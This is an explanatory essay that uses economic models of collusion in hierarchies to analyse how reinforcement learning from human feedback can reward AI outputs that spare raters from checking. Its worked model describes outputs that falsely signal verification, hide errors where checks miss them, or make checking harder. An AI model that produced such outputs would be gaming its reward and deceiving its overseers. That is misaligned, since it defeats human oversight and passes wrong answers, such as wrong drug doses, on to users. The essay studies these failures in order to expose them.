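# How AI outputs can win approval by saving raters the effort of checking

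## Raters, trained models and hidden payments in hierarchies

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers. Suppose one of these raters has three minutes to decide whether to approve a 500-word answer about the right dose of a blood-pressure drug. Reading it takes about two minutes, which leaves too little time to look up the dose properly. If the answer is well laid out, names a source and ends by saying that the doses match the manufacturer's label, she can approve it without much unease. A rambling answer with no sources would leave her to hunt for the right figure or approve it with a bad conscience. The tidy answer therefore benefits her by sparing her a few minutes of work that she no longer feels obliged to do. The company is paying for that work, but it sees only her approval and can't tell from it whether she checked the dose.

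Since the 1980s, economists have studied a similar arrangement in organisations, where a supervisor is lenient with subordinates in return for favours. Much of their theory also applies to training AI models, though some of it only loosely.

The scene is close to real working conditions, although raters more often compare two answers or score one on a scale than press a single button. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that contractors who judged answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, could earn as little as $14 an hour and face deadlines as short as three minutes. At that wage, three minutes of checking cost 70 cents. Their instructions included an example about doses of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Under the same instructions, raters were to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web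 search", and they did not need to do a "rigorous fact check" when they assessed helpfulness.

Raters still reported time pressure two years later. In a Guardian article of September 2025 (reposted by the sociologist Antonio Casilli in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025), a rater of Google's Gemini said her time per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Another recalled a supervisor telling her to "just get the numbers done". Google replied to both reports that the ratings do not directly affect its models. The workers' accounts are therefore good evidence of how little time raters get, but weaker evidence of what any particular model learned from the ratings.

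People still do this work in 2026. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes people reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Some raters find their own ways to save effort. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays 404 Media's reporting on OpenAI's trainers, under a headline that they had "cheated with AI".

### How ratings train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its standard steps. The model in training, called the policy, produces two or more outputs for the same request, and raters mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes this as a model of human preferences that serves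 as the reward function. The developer then adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher with the reward model, which replaces the raters at this stage because optimisation needs far more judgments than people could supply.

Developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

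Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two outputs. If two answers are equally correct but one ends with a reassuring line about its sources, and hurried raters prefer that one 60% of the time, the formula gives it a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Optimisation can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. The developer typically maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from the policy's starting point. At the optimum, the odds of the favoured output grow by a factor of $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 58, so a closing line that appeared in 5% of answers before training appears in about 75% afterwards. These numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the exact optimum, but any preference for the line would still make it more common.

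None of this requires intention. The reassuring line may first appear by chance, or because people often write that way in the text from which the policy first learned. It spreads because answers that contain it score higher, and the policy needs no representation of raters, their deadlines or their fatigue. The reward model receives no record of why raters chose as they did. If half of them liked the line because it led them to the right page of the source, and the other half because it let them skip the source, the data record the same preference for both. Raters' tastes also reach the policy through some newer methods that skip the reward model and, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, update the policy directly on the preference data.

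According to 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a Chinese-language feature on data workers, chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much practical use. Software was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. For other kinds of work, AI companies have since spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work.

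### Tirole's engineer

The economic theory starts with Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that he published in a journal the following year. He modelled a hierarchy with a principal at the top, an agent at the bottom who does all the productive work, and a supervisor between them whose only job is to find out about the agent's work and report on it. His examples include manager, foreman and worker; government, defence department and defence contractor; and the economics profession, the PhD adviser and the PhD student.

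The principal cannot see how hard the agent works. The principal, supervisor and agent all see an outcome, and the supervisor also sees some information about the agent's effort. His report goes to everyone. Overt rewards are payments that all three know about, and they depend only on the outcome and the report. Hidden transfers, or side transfers, are payments between the agent and the supervisor that the principal cannot observe, or at least cannot use as evidence.

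In Tirole's main illustration, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. On its own, the company can base payments only on delivery, because the faults show up too late or too unclearly to be used. A production engineer counts the faults in a sample of fixed size and reports the number. If there are no hidden payments, the company can pay the engineer a flat wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and pay the worker less the more faults the engineer reports. The company then knows as much as if it had inspected the pieces itself, and the inspection costs it only the engineer's wage.

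Hidden transfers undo this. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the worker gets 100 for a clean report and loses 10 for each reported fault, and the engineer finds five faults. An honest report costs the worker 50, so he can pay the engineer 20 to report none, and both come out ahead. The company might try to outbid the worker by paying the engineer 10 for every fault he reports. But then their combined pay no longer falls as faults rise, and since they can divide it as they like, careful work gains them nothing. Under any scheme of this kind, the worker makes as little effort as he can and the company learns nothing it can use. "With covert transfers, the supervisor is completely useless", Tirole wrote, and the company would do better not to hire one.

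He called this an extreme case. It depends on the company seeing nothing except delivery. If the principal can observe something that varies with quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that, which gives him a reason to press the agent. The principal also benefits if side payments lose value in transfer. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, restated a later model of Tirole's in which part of every side payment may be lost, making a bribe worth less to the supervisor than it costs the agent. The principal can then outbid the agent, and a supervisor is worth having despite the threat of collusion. Baliga proved that this holds even when nobody can verify the supervisor's evidence. The advantage disappears if bribes lose no value.

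### Favours in kind

For convenience, Tirole treated the transfers as money, but in most of the situations he had in mind they were non-monetary, because money leaves a trace that the principal can use as proof. When a foreman covers for his workers, they in return refrain from unrest and strikes and don't take complaints over his head. Tirole drew here on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had found foremen siding with their employees in a state tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency. Similarly, defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with.

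The government can see whom the contractor hires, but he can always reply that he hired the official for his talent, and sometimes that will be true. Tirole noted that a principal can hardly act on a transfer it observes when the transfer might be justified. An AI developer has the same problem with outputs that are pleasant to judge. The developer wants clear layouts, short summaries and lists of sources for its customers. When it sees more of them after a round of training, it cannot tell from their presence whether they helped raters check the outputs or avoid checking them.

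### Collusion before and after the check

*Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a cost of supervision and a second kind of collusion to Tirole's model. In ex post collusion, the supervisor checks, finds something and agrees to report something else, as Tirole's engineer does. In ex ante collusion, the kind they added, the agent rewards the supervisor for not checking. *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies Under Moral Hazard* (Açıkgöz, 2018) gives the example of a police officer and his superior who share the Mafia's money and ignore what the Mafia does.

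Açıkgöz remarked that economists had largely ignored the ex ante kind, and showed that a contract which prevents one kind does not automatically prevent the other. A penalty for falsifying findings does little to deter a supervisor who has no findings to falsify. The rater with three minutes is more like the police officer than the engineer, because she never looks up the dose and so doesn't discover an error she could conceal.

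### Developer, rater and policy

| Tier | Tirole's factory | AI training | What it has to go on in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Company | Developer | The output and the rating, but not the care behind the rating |
| Supervisor | Engineer | Rater, a person or an AI grader | The output, and whatever a check turns up |
| Agent | Worker | Policy | The request; training then makes approved kinds of output more likely |

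Most economic work on AI raters models only two parties, with the company as principal and the rater as agent. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), for example, assumes that unmonitored annotators will provide "random effort-saving annotations". *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) likewise studies a company that can inspect only a sample of an annotator's work. Random ratings make the reward model noisier, but they don't favour any particular kind of output. Adding the model being trained as a third party changes this, because its outputs can differ in how much effort they save the rater. Careless approvals then favour the outputs that save the most effort, and training amplifies that bias.

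The comparison with collusion is inexact in one respect, because economists use the word for a hidden arrangement between two parties, and a policy and a rater arrange nothing. The gains still follow the same pattern. The policy's outputs win approval, the rater saves time, and the developer pays for a check that did not take place. The absence of a bargain may even make this pattern harder to break up. Tirole's colluders usually need a long relationship to hold each other to their word, so a principal can disrupt them by moving supervisors around. A policy and a rater have no promises to keep, and a reassuring closing line works even on a rater who has never seen the policy's outputs before, so moving raters around may not help.

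Treating saved effort as the side transfer is a larger departure from Tirole, and it extends his model rather than restating one of his results. He took the supervisor's effort as given. His supervisor cares only about income and saves nothing by skipping an inspection. Tirole did suggest the choice of supervisory effort as a worthwhile extension, and guessed that it could strengthen the tendency to cover up, since a supervisor who reports a mistake may be admitting that he supervised too little. Bac and Kucuksenel come closer because they model costly supervision, but their agent still gives the supervisor something in exchange for inattention. In the rating case, the inattention is itself the favour, because the rater benefits from doing less work.

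The rater could skip the check for any output. The output affects how safe or reasonable skipping seems, and her choice depends on how much effort the check would take and how likely she already thinks the answer is to be right. If she knows that she hasn't verified the dose and is glad of the time saved, she has accepted a hidden payment in the form of that time, but if the closing line leads her to believe that somebody has verified the dose, she has been deceived and may have worked as hard as ever. The developer loses in both cases if the dose is wrong. It loses nothing when an answer saves her time by quoting the sentence from the label that gives the dose and linking to the page, so that she can catch a wrong figure in twenty seconds.

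## How saved effort can buy approval: a worked model

Whether the rater looks up the blood-pressure dose depends on how much effort the lookup takes and what she risks by skipping it. A small model makes this trade-off exact. The rater can approve an answer at once or check it first, and features of the answer affect which option costs her less. The examples express these costs in made-up sums of money.

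The answer is right with probability $p$, its true accuracy. The rater doesn't know $p$, and before checking she estimates it as $q$, the answer's believed accuracy. A proper check has a checking cost $c$, her time and effort priced in money, and exposes a wrong answer with probability $d$, the detection rate. For simplicity, a check never marks a right answer as wrong. If she approves the answer, the developer audits her verdict with probability $a$. If the audit finds that the answer is wrong, she incurs a penalty $L$, such as a lost bonus or fewer tasks the next week.

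Suppose she would approve the answer if she didn't check it. By her own estimate, an unchecked approval then costs her $(1-q)aL$ in penalties on average. A check costs her $c$ and still leaves penalties of $(1-q)(1-d)aL$ for the errors it misses. Checking therefore pays only if

$$c < d(1-q)aL$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that she would find the error, times the penalty she could expect for approving it. It includes neither the patient who might take the wrong dose nor the developer's reputation. Unless she cares about them for their own sake, they affect her decision only as far as the developer has built them into $a$ and $L$.

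If she doesn't check, she approves everything, so the policy's approval rate is 1. If she checks, she rejects the errors she finds, and the rate is $1-d(1-p)$. Whether she checks depends on her belief $q$, but what she finds depends on the true accuracy $p$. Few raters would do this calculation, but the argument only requires that they check less when checking takes more effort or seems less likely to spare them a penalty.

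### Payment and deception

Suppose a check costs the rater one dollar, the pay for a little over four minutes of work at the 14 dollars an hour that some of Bard's raters earned. She knows that 70% of the answers are right, and a check finds every error. The expected penalty for a false approval, $aL$, is 6 dollars, perhaps because one approval in ten is audited and a false one then costs her 60 dollars. A check is therefore worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.80 dollars to her, which is 80 cents more than it costs. So she checks each answer and approves the 70% that are right.

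Now every answer ends with a line saying that the doses match the manufacturer's label. The answers are still wrong 30% of the time, but the line raises her belief that an answer is right to 90%, so a check seems worth only 60 cents. She skips the one-dollar check, expecting to save 40 cents. Her expected penalties are actually 1.80 dollars, so she loses 80 cents on average. Approval rises to 100%. This is deception, because she would have checked if she had known the real odds.

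The same approval rate can occur without misleading her. Suppose the closing line is removed and the developer halves its audits, so that $aL$ falls to 3 dollars. She still correctly estimates the accuracy at 70%. A check is worth 90 cents to her and costs a dollar, so she skips it, and this time she really is 10 cents better off. Her gain from the saved time comes at the developer's expense. If each false approval costs the developer 20 dollars, it loses an average of 6 dollars per answer, while she gains 10 cents.

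In general, skipping a check saves her $c-d(1-p)aL$, but the saving she expects has $q$ in place of $p$. If the true saving is positive, she gains by skipping. If it is negative and she skips anyway, she has been misled about the accuracy. She can also gain and be misled at once. With the closing line and the halved audits together, she expects to save 70 cents but saves only 10. A developer who told her the true accuracy would get her to check again where the true saving is negative, but not where it is positive.

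In the final case, the audits stay halved, but the answer quotes the sentence from the label and links to the page. This is genuine ease of checking, because errors are easier to find and a check is no less reliable. The cost of a check falls to 25 cents while its value stays at 90 cents, so she checks again and approval drops back to 70%.

| Situation (true accuracy 70%) | Checking cost, dollars | Believed accuracy | Expected penalty $aL$, dollars | Value of a check to her, dollars | Her choice | Approved | False approvals per 100 answers |
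|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1.00 | 70% | 6 | 1.80 | Checks | 70% | 0 |
| Reassuring closing line | 1.00 | 90% | 6 | 0.60 | Skips | 100% | 30 |
| Fewer audits | 1.00 | 70% | 3 | 0.90 | Skips | 100% | 30 |
| Fewer audits, quotation and link | 0.25 | 70% | 3 | 0.90 | Checks | 70% | 0 |

The answer in the last row, with the quotation and link, is best for both the developer and the rater. The developer gets no false approvals, and the rater spends 25 cents each time instead of risking 90 cents in penalties. But this answer wins approval less often than the one without the link, so a policy trained on approval alone would learn to leave the link out.

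### Three ways to win approval without a check

In the plain case, the rater stops checking if the believed accuracy rises above 83%, the detection rate falls below 56%, or the checking cost exceeds $1.80. An output can cause any of these changes.

Apparent checking raises $q$. It includes any feature that makes an output look verified without making its errors easier to find, such as the closing line or a list of sources that don't support the text. Real accuracy also raises $q$, so more errors can get past the rater when the policy improves. Suppose the policy's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and the rater knows it. At 80%, a check is worth 1.20 dollars, so she checks and no error gets through. At 90%, it is worth 60 cents, so she stops checking, and one approval in ten is false.

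Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, found a related effect in a model of product design. A designer chooses how good a product is and how hard it is to evaluate, and a consumer decides whether to accept it. Once the designer's interests come close enough to the consumer's, products become both better and more complex, because a consumer who trusts the designer relies less on her own evaluation.

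A misleading cue should stop working if raters learn. To raise a rater's belief that an answer is right from 70% to 90%, the closing line has to be almost four times as common in right answers as in wrong ones. That may be true before training, if the people who say they looked something up are mostly those who did. But if training for approval makes the line equally common in right and wrong answers, it carries no information, and a rater who tracked how often answers with the line were right would go back to 70% and resume checking. The consumers in Asriyan and colleagues' model are like that rater, because their beliefs match what designers actually do.

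Real people seem to be slower. In the laboratory experiment in *Complex Disclosure*, senders had to report their private information truthfully but could make the report as complex as they liked. They chose complex reports more than half the time. This worked because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing those reports, possibly because they were naive about why the reports were complex or overconfident in their ability to read them. The experiment tested complexity rather than a reassuring line, but the result is still a reason to doubt that raters would quickly discount a feature that outputs carry because it wins approval.

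An output lowers $d$ when its errors are in places the usual check doesn't cover. For example, "Take the dose your doctor would normally recommend" is hard to refute from a label. Approval then rises even if the rater keeps checking. At a detection rate of 60%, a check is still worth 1.08 dollars, more than the dollar it costs, so she makes it, but she approves 82% of the answers instead of 70%. Below 56%, she stops checking and approves everything. If she wrongly believes that her checks still catch every error, she keeps paying a dollar for a check that finds much less than she thinks, so the deception leaves her worse off and saves her no work.

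Raising $c$ is the crudest of the three. An answer might cite a 60-page document without a page number, so that finding the dose takes ten minutes. She is then glad to skip a check that the answer made longer. She ends up worse off than with a plain answer, but her approval shows only that she accepted the answer.

While the rater checks, each extra percentage point of true accuracy raises the policy's approval by $d$ points. Once she stops, accuracy no longer affects approval. This also hurts the developer, because training on her verdicts no longer favours right answers over wrong ones. Asriyan and colleagues get a similar result for designers who earn more from a bad product than from a good one. When the consumer's opinion of their products is high enough, these designers do better by making bad ones.

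### When easy checking wins approval

So far the rater has approved whatever she didn't check. She could reject it instead, depending on how much each kind of mistake would hurt her. *Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) models this choice with a certifier who suffers one loss for approving a bad product and another for rejecting a good one. The rater leans towards approval if her expected loss from approving is smaller than from rejecting. If the two losses are equal, she does so when she believes the accuracy is above one half.

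Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time, the rater knows this, and either error carries an expected penalty of 6 dollars. Approving without checking would cost her 4.20 dollars and rejecting without checking 1.80, so she rejects. A perfect check is worth 1.80 dollars to her, as in the plain case above, but here checking helps the policy. If the check costs 2 dollars, she rejects everything. If a link lowers the cost to one dollar or less, she checks and approves the 30% of answers that are right. Approval rises from zero to 30%, so training on approval would favour the link.

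With equal penalties of $6 and a checking cost of $1, the rater rejects without checking if she believes accuracy is below 17%, approves without checking if she believes it is above 83%, and checks in between. Cutting the checking cost to 25 cents widens the range in which she checks to about 4% to 96%. The policy gains approvals between 4% and 17%, where she used to reject everything, and loses some between 83% and 96%, where she used to approve everything.

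Both economic models divide into the same two cases. In Perez-Richet and Prady's model, a more complex report is harder to understand, so the certifier learns less from it. Knowing less makes her stricter if she leans towards rejection, so the sender does best to simplify. If she leans towards approval, knowing less makes her more lenient, and the sender may do better to complicate the report. This doesn't always help, because a sender with a good product also loses something when the certifier finds it harder to tell good from bad. Perez-Richet and Prady show that the sender does better to complicate if, among other conditions, even the certifier's closest scrutiny only weakly separates good products from bad ones. A rater with three minutes and a web search is often in roughly that position.

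In Asriyan and colleagues' model, too, designers tend to complicate a product when the consumer would otherwise accept it and simplify it when the consumer would otherwise refuse. If the consumer is optimistic enough, even the designer of a good product complicates it, because the consumer's evaluation is noisy and might lead her to reject the product by mistake. The checks in the worked model never reject a right answer, but real checks do. If a check rejected one right answer in ten, a policy that was always right would get 90% approval with checks and 100% without them. Training on approval would then reward even that policy for avoiding checks.

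A rater who leans towards rejection can still be misled by an answer that only appears to have been checked. If a confident closing line persuades her that the earlier policy, which is right 30% of the time, is right 90% of the time, she approves every answer unchecked. She expects to save 40 cents per answer by not checking, but she loses 3.20 dollars. The policy wins 100% approval with the line, compared with 30% with the link. If the line raised her belief only to 50%, a check would be worth 3 dollars, its maximum, so she would check and approve only the 30% of answers that are right.

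### Choosing between two outputs

When the rater compares two answers, the checking condition carries over with one more term. Suppose that she risks a penalty only if she prefers a wrong answer when the other was right. If she leans towards answer A, a check of A pays when

$$c < d(1-q_A)\,q_B\,aL$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the believed accuracies of the two answers. With both at 70% and the penalty at its original 6 dollars, a perfect check is worth 1.26 dollars, compared with 1.80 when she judges a single answer. She has somewhat less reason to check, because an error in her choice costs her nothing if the other answer was wrong as well. If a closing line lifts A to 90%, the value falls to 42 cents. At a checking cost of one dollar she picks A every time, and in 21% of cases she prefers a wrong answer to a right one.

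Being genuinely easier to check helps an answer more in a comparison than it did when the answer was rated alone. Suppose again that both answers look 70% likely to be right, but B links to the page, so checking it costs 25 cents. One perfect check settles the choice, so she checks B because it is cheaper. She prefers B if it is right, which happens 70% of the time, and A otherwise. Without a check, she would have had to choose at random. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% win rate gives B a lead of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With the link, B wins only as often as it is right, so a true accuracy of 40% would give it a 40% win rate.

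B can keep this advantage even if A includes a reassuring line. If the rater believes A is 90% accurate, checking B is still worth 42 cents and costs 25 cents, so B still wins 70% of comparisons. But if the developer halves its audits, the check is worth only 21 cents, and A wins every comparison.

Asriyan and colleagues found that competition pushes designers in the same direction. Products become better and simpler when a consumer who turns one down is likely to meet another designer. She has less to lose by refusing, so she no longer accepts a product she is unsure about. But she bears the consequences of her own choice, whereas a rater mostly faces penalties from the developer.

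AI training also differs in that the two answers usually come from the same policy. Once both include the closing line, the rater believes each is 90% accurate. Checking either one is then worth 54 cents to her but costs a dollar, so she guesses, and her choices give no information about which answer was right.

### Collusion without an agreement

One objection to the whole analogy is that most models of collusion assume a side deal, while a policy and a rater agree to nothing. Açıkgöz points out that models without a time dimension simply assume the parties can hold each other to the deal.

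*Monitoring and Collusion* (Acemoglu 1994) showed that a supervisor may cover for an agent even when the two can't make a deal. In the model, the supervisor is an auditor who reports to shareholders on a manager's project. The manager wants the project to continue whatever its prospects, while the shareholders want to end it if it is bad. Each year the auditor finds out whether the project is bad. Sometimes she has hard evidence, which she cannot conceal. Otherwise she has only her professional opinion, which she can keep to herself. No money passes between her and the manager, but he can dismiss her, and the job pays her more than enough to make up for the effort it takes.

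Acemoglu gave four conditions for her to stay quiet:

- She and the manager have a long-term relationship.
- The manager can credibly threaten to fire her.
- The shareholders don't take her dismissal as proof that the project is bad.
- She expects to earn more from keeping the job than she would without it.

The third condition, the least obvious, can hold because the auditor also has other duties, such as detecting fraud inside the firm, and auditors sometimes fail at them. If shareholders expect every auditor to keep quiet about a bad project, they assume any dismissed auditor was incompetent. The manager can then dismiss an honest auditor without harming himself and wait for the next one to cooperate.

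Future income can give her a strong reason to keep quiet. Suppose the job brings her 10 a year above its costs, she values next year's money at 90% of this year's, and she has a 5% chance each year of losing the job for failing in her other duties. Keeping the job is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 69. Without a bonus for honesty, she keeps quiet about the bad project unless she expects to pay more than that in fines.

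Acemoglu's result answers the part of the objection that concerns agreements. A supervisor can suppress what she knows because of what she expects to happen, without having promised anything. His mechanism fits AI training less well. The auditor protects her future income, while the rater saves effort immediately, on the same answer she approves. The manager punishes an honest auditor, but a policy cannot punish a strict rater, because in the standard method it has no information about who will judge its answer.

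Training does involve repetition of another kind. Outputs that spare raters effort win approval in one round and become more common in the next, which raises the policy's scores. Selection can therefore produce the behaviour that Acemoglu's manager chooses through foresight. But some of his remedies don't carry over to training. He suggests that shareholders can make collusion harder by taking away the manager's power to dismiss the auditor, or by giving the auditor's other duties to somebody else so that the manager can't use incompetence to explain a dismissal. Both remedies weaken the manager's threat to dismiss the auditor, and training involves no such threat.

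The developer could create one by accident. Suppose it drops raters who often disagree with their colleagues or with the reward model. If most raters approve a reassuring answer and one careful rater rejects it, she looks unreliable. In Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion*, the agent's threat depends on how the principal interprets a disagreement between agent and supervisor, and that interpretation depends on whether the principal expects collusion. The careful rater would be in much the same position, except that the developer, not the manager, would fire her. Her best choice would then depend on what she expected other raters to do.

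One version of the auditing model has the same feature. Acemoglu found that if a new auditor reports before the shareholders decide whether to continue the project, there are two stable outcomes, one in which all auditors keep quiet and one in which none do. An auditor who expects her successor to be honest can be honest without risking her job, because firing her wouldn't help the manager. A pool of raters whom the developer judges by their agreement with each other could likewise settle into careful checking or mutual leniency.

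### Effort saved whatever the verdict

A more damaging objection is that a tidy answer saves the rater effort whichever verdict she gives, whereas a bribe is paid for a particular verdict. Clear headings shorten her reading even if she rejects the answer. She has no reason to approve it in return, so the saved effort shouldn't count as a side transfer.

This is right for much of the saved effort. If both verdicts take a single click, neither the reading time she saves nor the effort she saves by not checking favours either verdict. Skipping a check favours approval only when she already leans that way because, given her beliefs and the penalties, approving unchecked has a lower expected penalty than rejecting unchecked. Gratitude might also favour approval, since Tirole counted mutual affection and respect among the hidden transfers in workshops, but the model leaves it out.

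Acemoglu mentions that a manager can reward an auditor by making the financial records easy to get. The manager can be less helpful next year if he dislikes her report, but a rater benefits from clear headings even if she rejects the output. Saved effort can therefore work as a reward for approval only if something else makes it depend on the verdict.

The developer's own rules can do that. Many kinds of review ask for written reasons when the reviewer rejects something and only a click when she approves it. Suppose that writing up a rejection costs the rater an amount $w$. Finding an error then spares her the expected penalty but obliges her to write, and the checking condition becomes

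$$c < d(1-q)(aL-w)$$

In the plain case, a check costs 1 dollar and the expected penalty is 6 dollars. If the write-up costs 3 dollars, or about 13 minutes at Bard's 14 dollars an hour, the value of a check falls from 1.80 dollars to 90 cents. That is less than the check costs, so the rater stops checking, even though the answer hasn't changed. Approving now saves her the check and any risk of the write-up, while rejecting without checking would save her only the check.

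Having to write up rejections can even make her approve an answer she distrusts. Suppose she believes an answer has only a 30% chance of being right, both penalties are 6 dollars, and a check costs 2.50 dollars. If rejection takes one click, she rejects the answer unchecked, at an expected cost of 1.80 dollars. If rejection requires a 3-dollar write-up, rejecting it unchecked costs 4.80 dollars. Checking first costs 4.60 dollars, because she will probably still have to write the rejection. Approving it unchecked costs only 4.20 dollars, so she approves it.

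If writing up a rejection costs her more than the expected penalty for a false approval, she also has a reason to ignore errors she finds by chance. For example, if audits are halved, so that a false approval costs her 3 dollars on average, and a write-up costs her 3.50 dollars in effort, she would approve a wrong dose that she happened to notice while reading. This is the simplest form of ex post collusion, and she is rewarded with the effort saved by not writing the rejection.

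## How people cut back on checking: permission prompts and explanations

The rater in the worked model checks an answer only when the effort of checking is less than the penalties she expects to avoid by doing so. People who use coding agents, AI models that write programs and run them, face a similar choice many times a day. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The user could work out what the command would do, or she could click "approve" and keep working. Over time, people usually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

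Such a user is usually checking on her own behalf, because she would bear any damage. If even she skips checks, a rater who checks for someone else has even less reason to do them.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

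Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall looks like fatigue, but even a tester who never tired might check less after many harmless prompts. Suppose she starts out as wary as someone who has seen one dangerous command in ten. After 50 harmless prompts, she would put the risk at one in 60, so a check would seem worth a sixth as much as at the start. The fall is also a comparison between different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. If that command was swapped in at a set time, the testers who clicked fastest would have seen the most prompts before it, and they may have been the least careful from the start.

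Low stakes could explain much of the overall result. A command that wipes a disk can't hurt testers whose own files are elsewhere, and the checking condition predicts that people with nothing to lose won't check. The 13.6% figure may therefore understate how careful people are on their own machines. It is more informative about raters, who are also paid to judge work whose failures will mostly hurt other people.

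Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with its own automated reviewer, so it had an interest in human review looking unreliable. It also called the testers "paid testers" in the text but "paid developers" in a chart caption, which leaves some doubt about how well they could judge a command. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wanted more independent evidence for some of the company's other claims but agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real".

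### Approval in daily use

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) gives a similar figure for Amazon's coding agent, 97.1% over one week. Both companies published these figures while promoting an automated reviewer.

These rates are weak evidence by themselves, because most commands are harmless and a perfect checker would approve those too. Skipping the check may even be sensible. If reading a command properly takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth 60 dollars an hour, each check costs her about 17 cents. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and she would always recognise it, checking is worthwhile only if a missed one would cost her more than about 170 dollars on average. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reported that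 players of a browser game caught roughly two-thirds of the threats they met. The players knew to expect threats, which appeared in about 34% of commands. This fits the idea that people look harder when they expect to find something, although the game differed from Anthropic's experiment in many other ways.

Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described cutting back on checking less as a calculation. They became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. The model can account for time pressure, which makes checking more burdensome, but not for habit, because someone who approves out of habit no longer weighs whether to check.

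Some users have stopped looking at individual prompts but still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give it more autonomy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. They seem to have replaced many small checks with occasional intervention, which may take less effort and catch as much.

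Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work but only 3% of single permission requests. This is the best evidence that they don't approve requests purely out of habit, since someone who clicked "approve" without thinking would presumably do so for plans too.

But plans differ from commands in several ways that matter to the checking condition. A bad plan can waste an afternoon, so a check is worth more. Users are also more likely to want something other than what a plan proposes, and may reject it without having found an error. And plans are easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts plans and previews of edits among the most informative things an agent can show for approval, and raw single-line commands among the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py".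 The prompt looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, so the user has to open the file to check it properly. Each of these differences would lead a user who weighs the effort of checking against its benefits to look harder at plans. We can't tell from the gap between 3% and 39% which difference contributed most.

Many people who carefully review an agent's finished code still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed the finished code and 67% among the rest, a difference well within chance. Wider trends may also contribute to lighter checking. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) found that code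 reviews had become faster and more permissive, but equally so in projects without agents.

### Mazes with an explanation

To test whether the effort and benefits of checking affect whether people check, researchers have to vary one factor and hold the rest constant. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, did this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts.

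The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also got an explanation, either a path highlighted on the maze or written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall. The highlighted path made checking genuinely easier, because a person who traced it could spot the error without solving the maze.

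| Change | Maze | People compared | Estimated fall in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added to the bare answer | Easy | 170 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path added to the bare answer | Medium | 170 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted path added to the bare answer | Hard | 170 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path in place of written directions | Medium | 170 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
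| Highlighted path in place of written directions | Hard | 170 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
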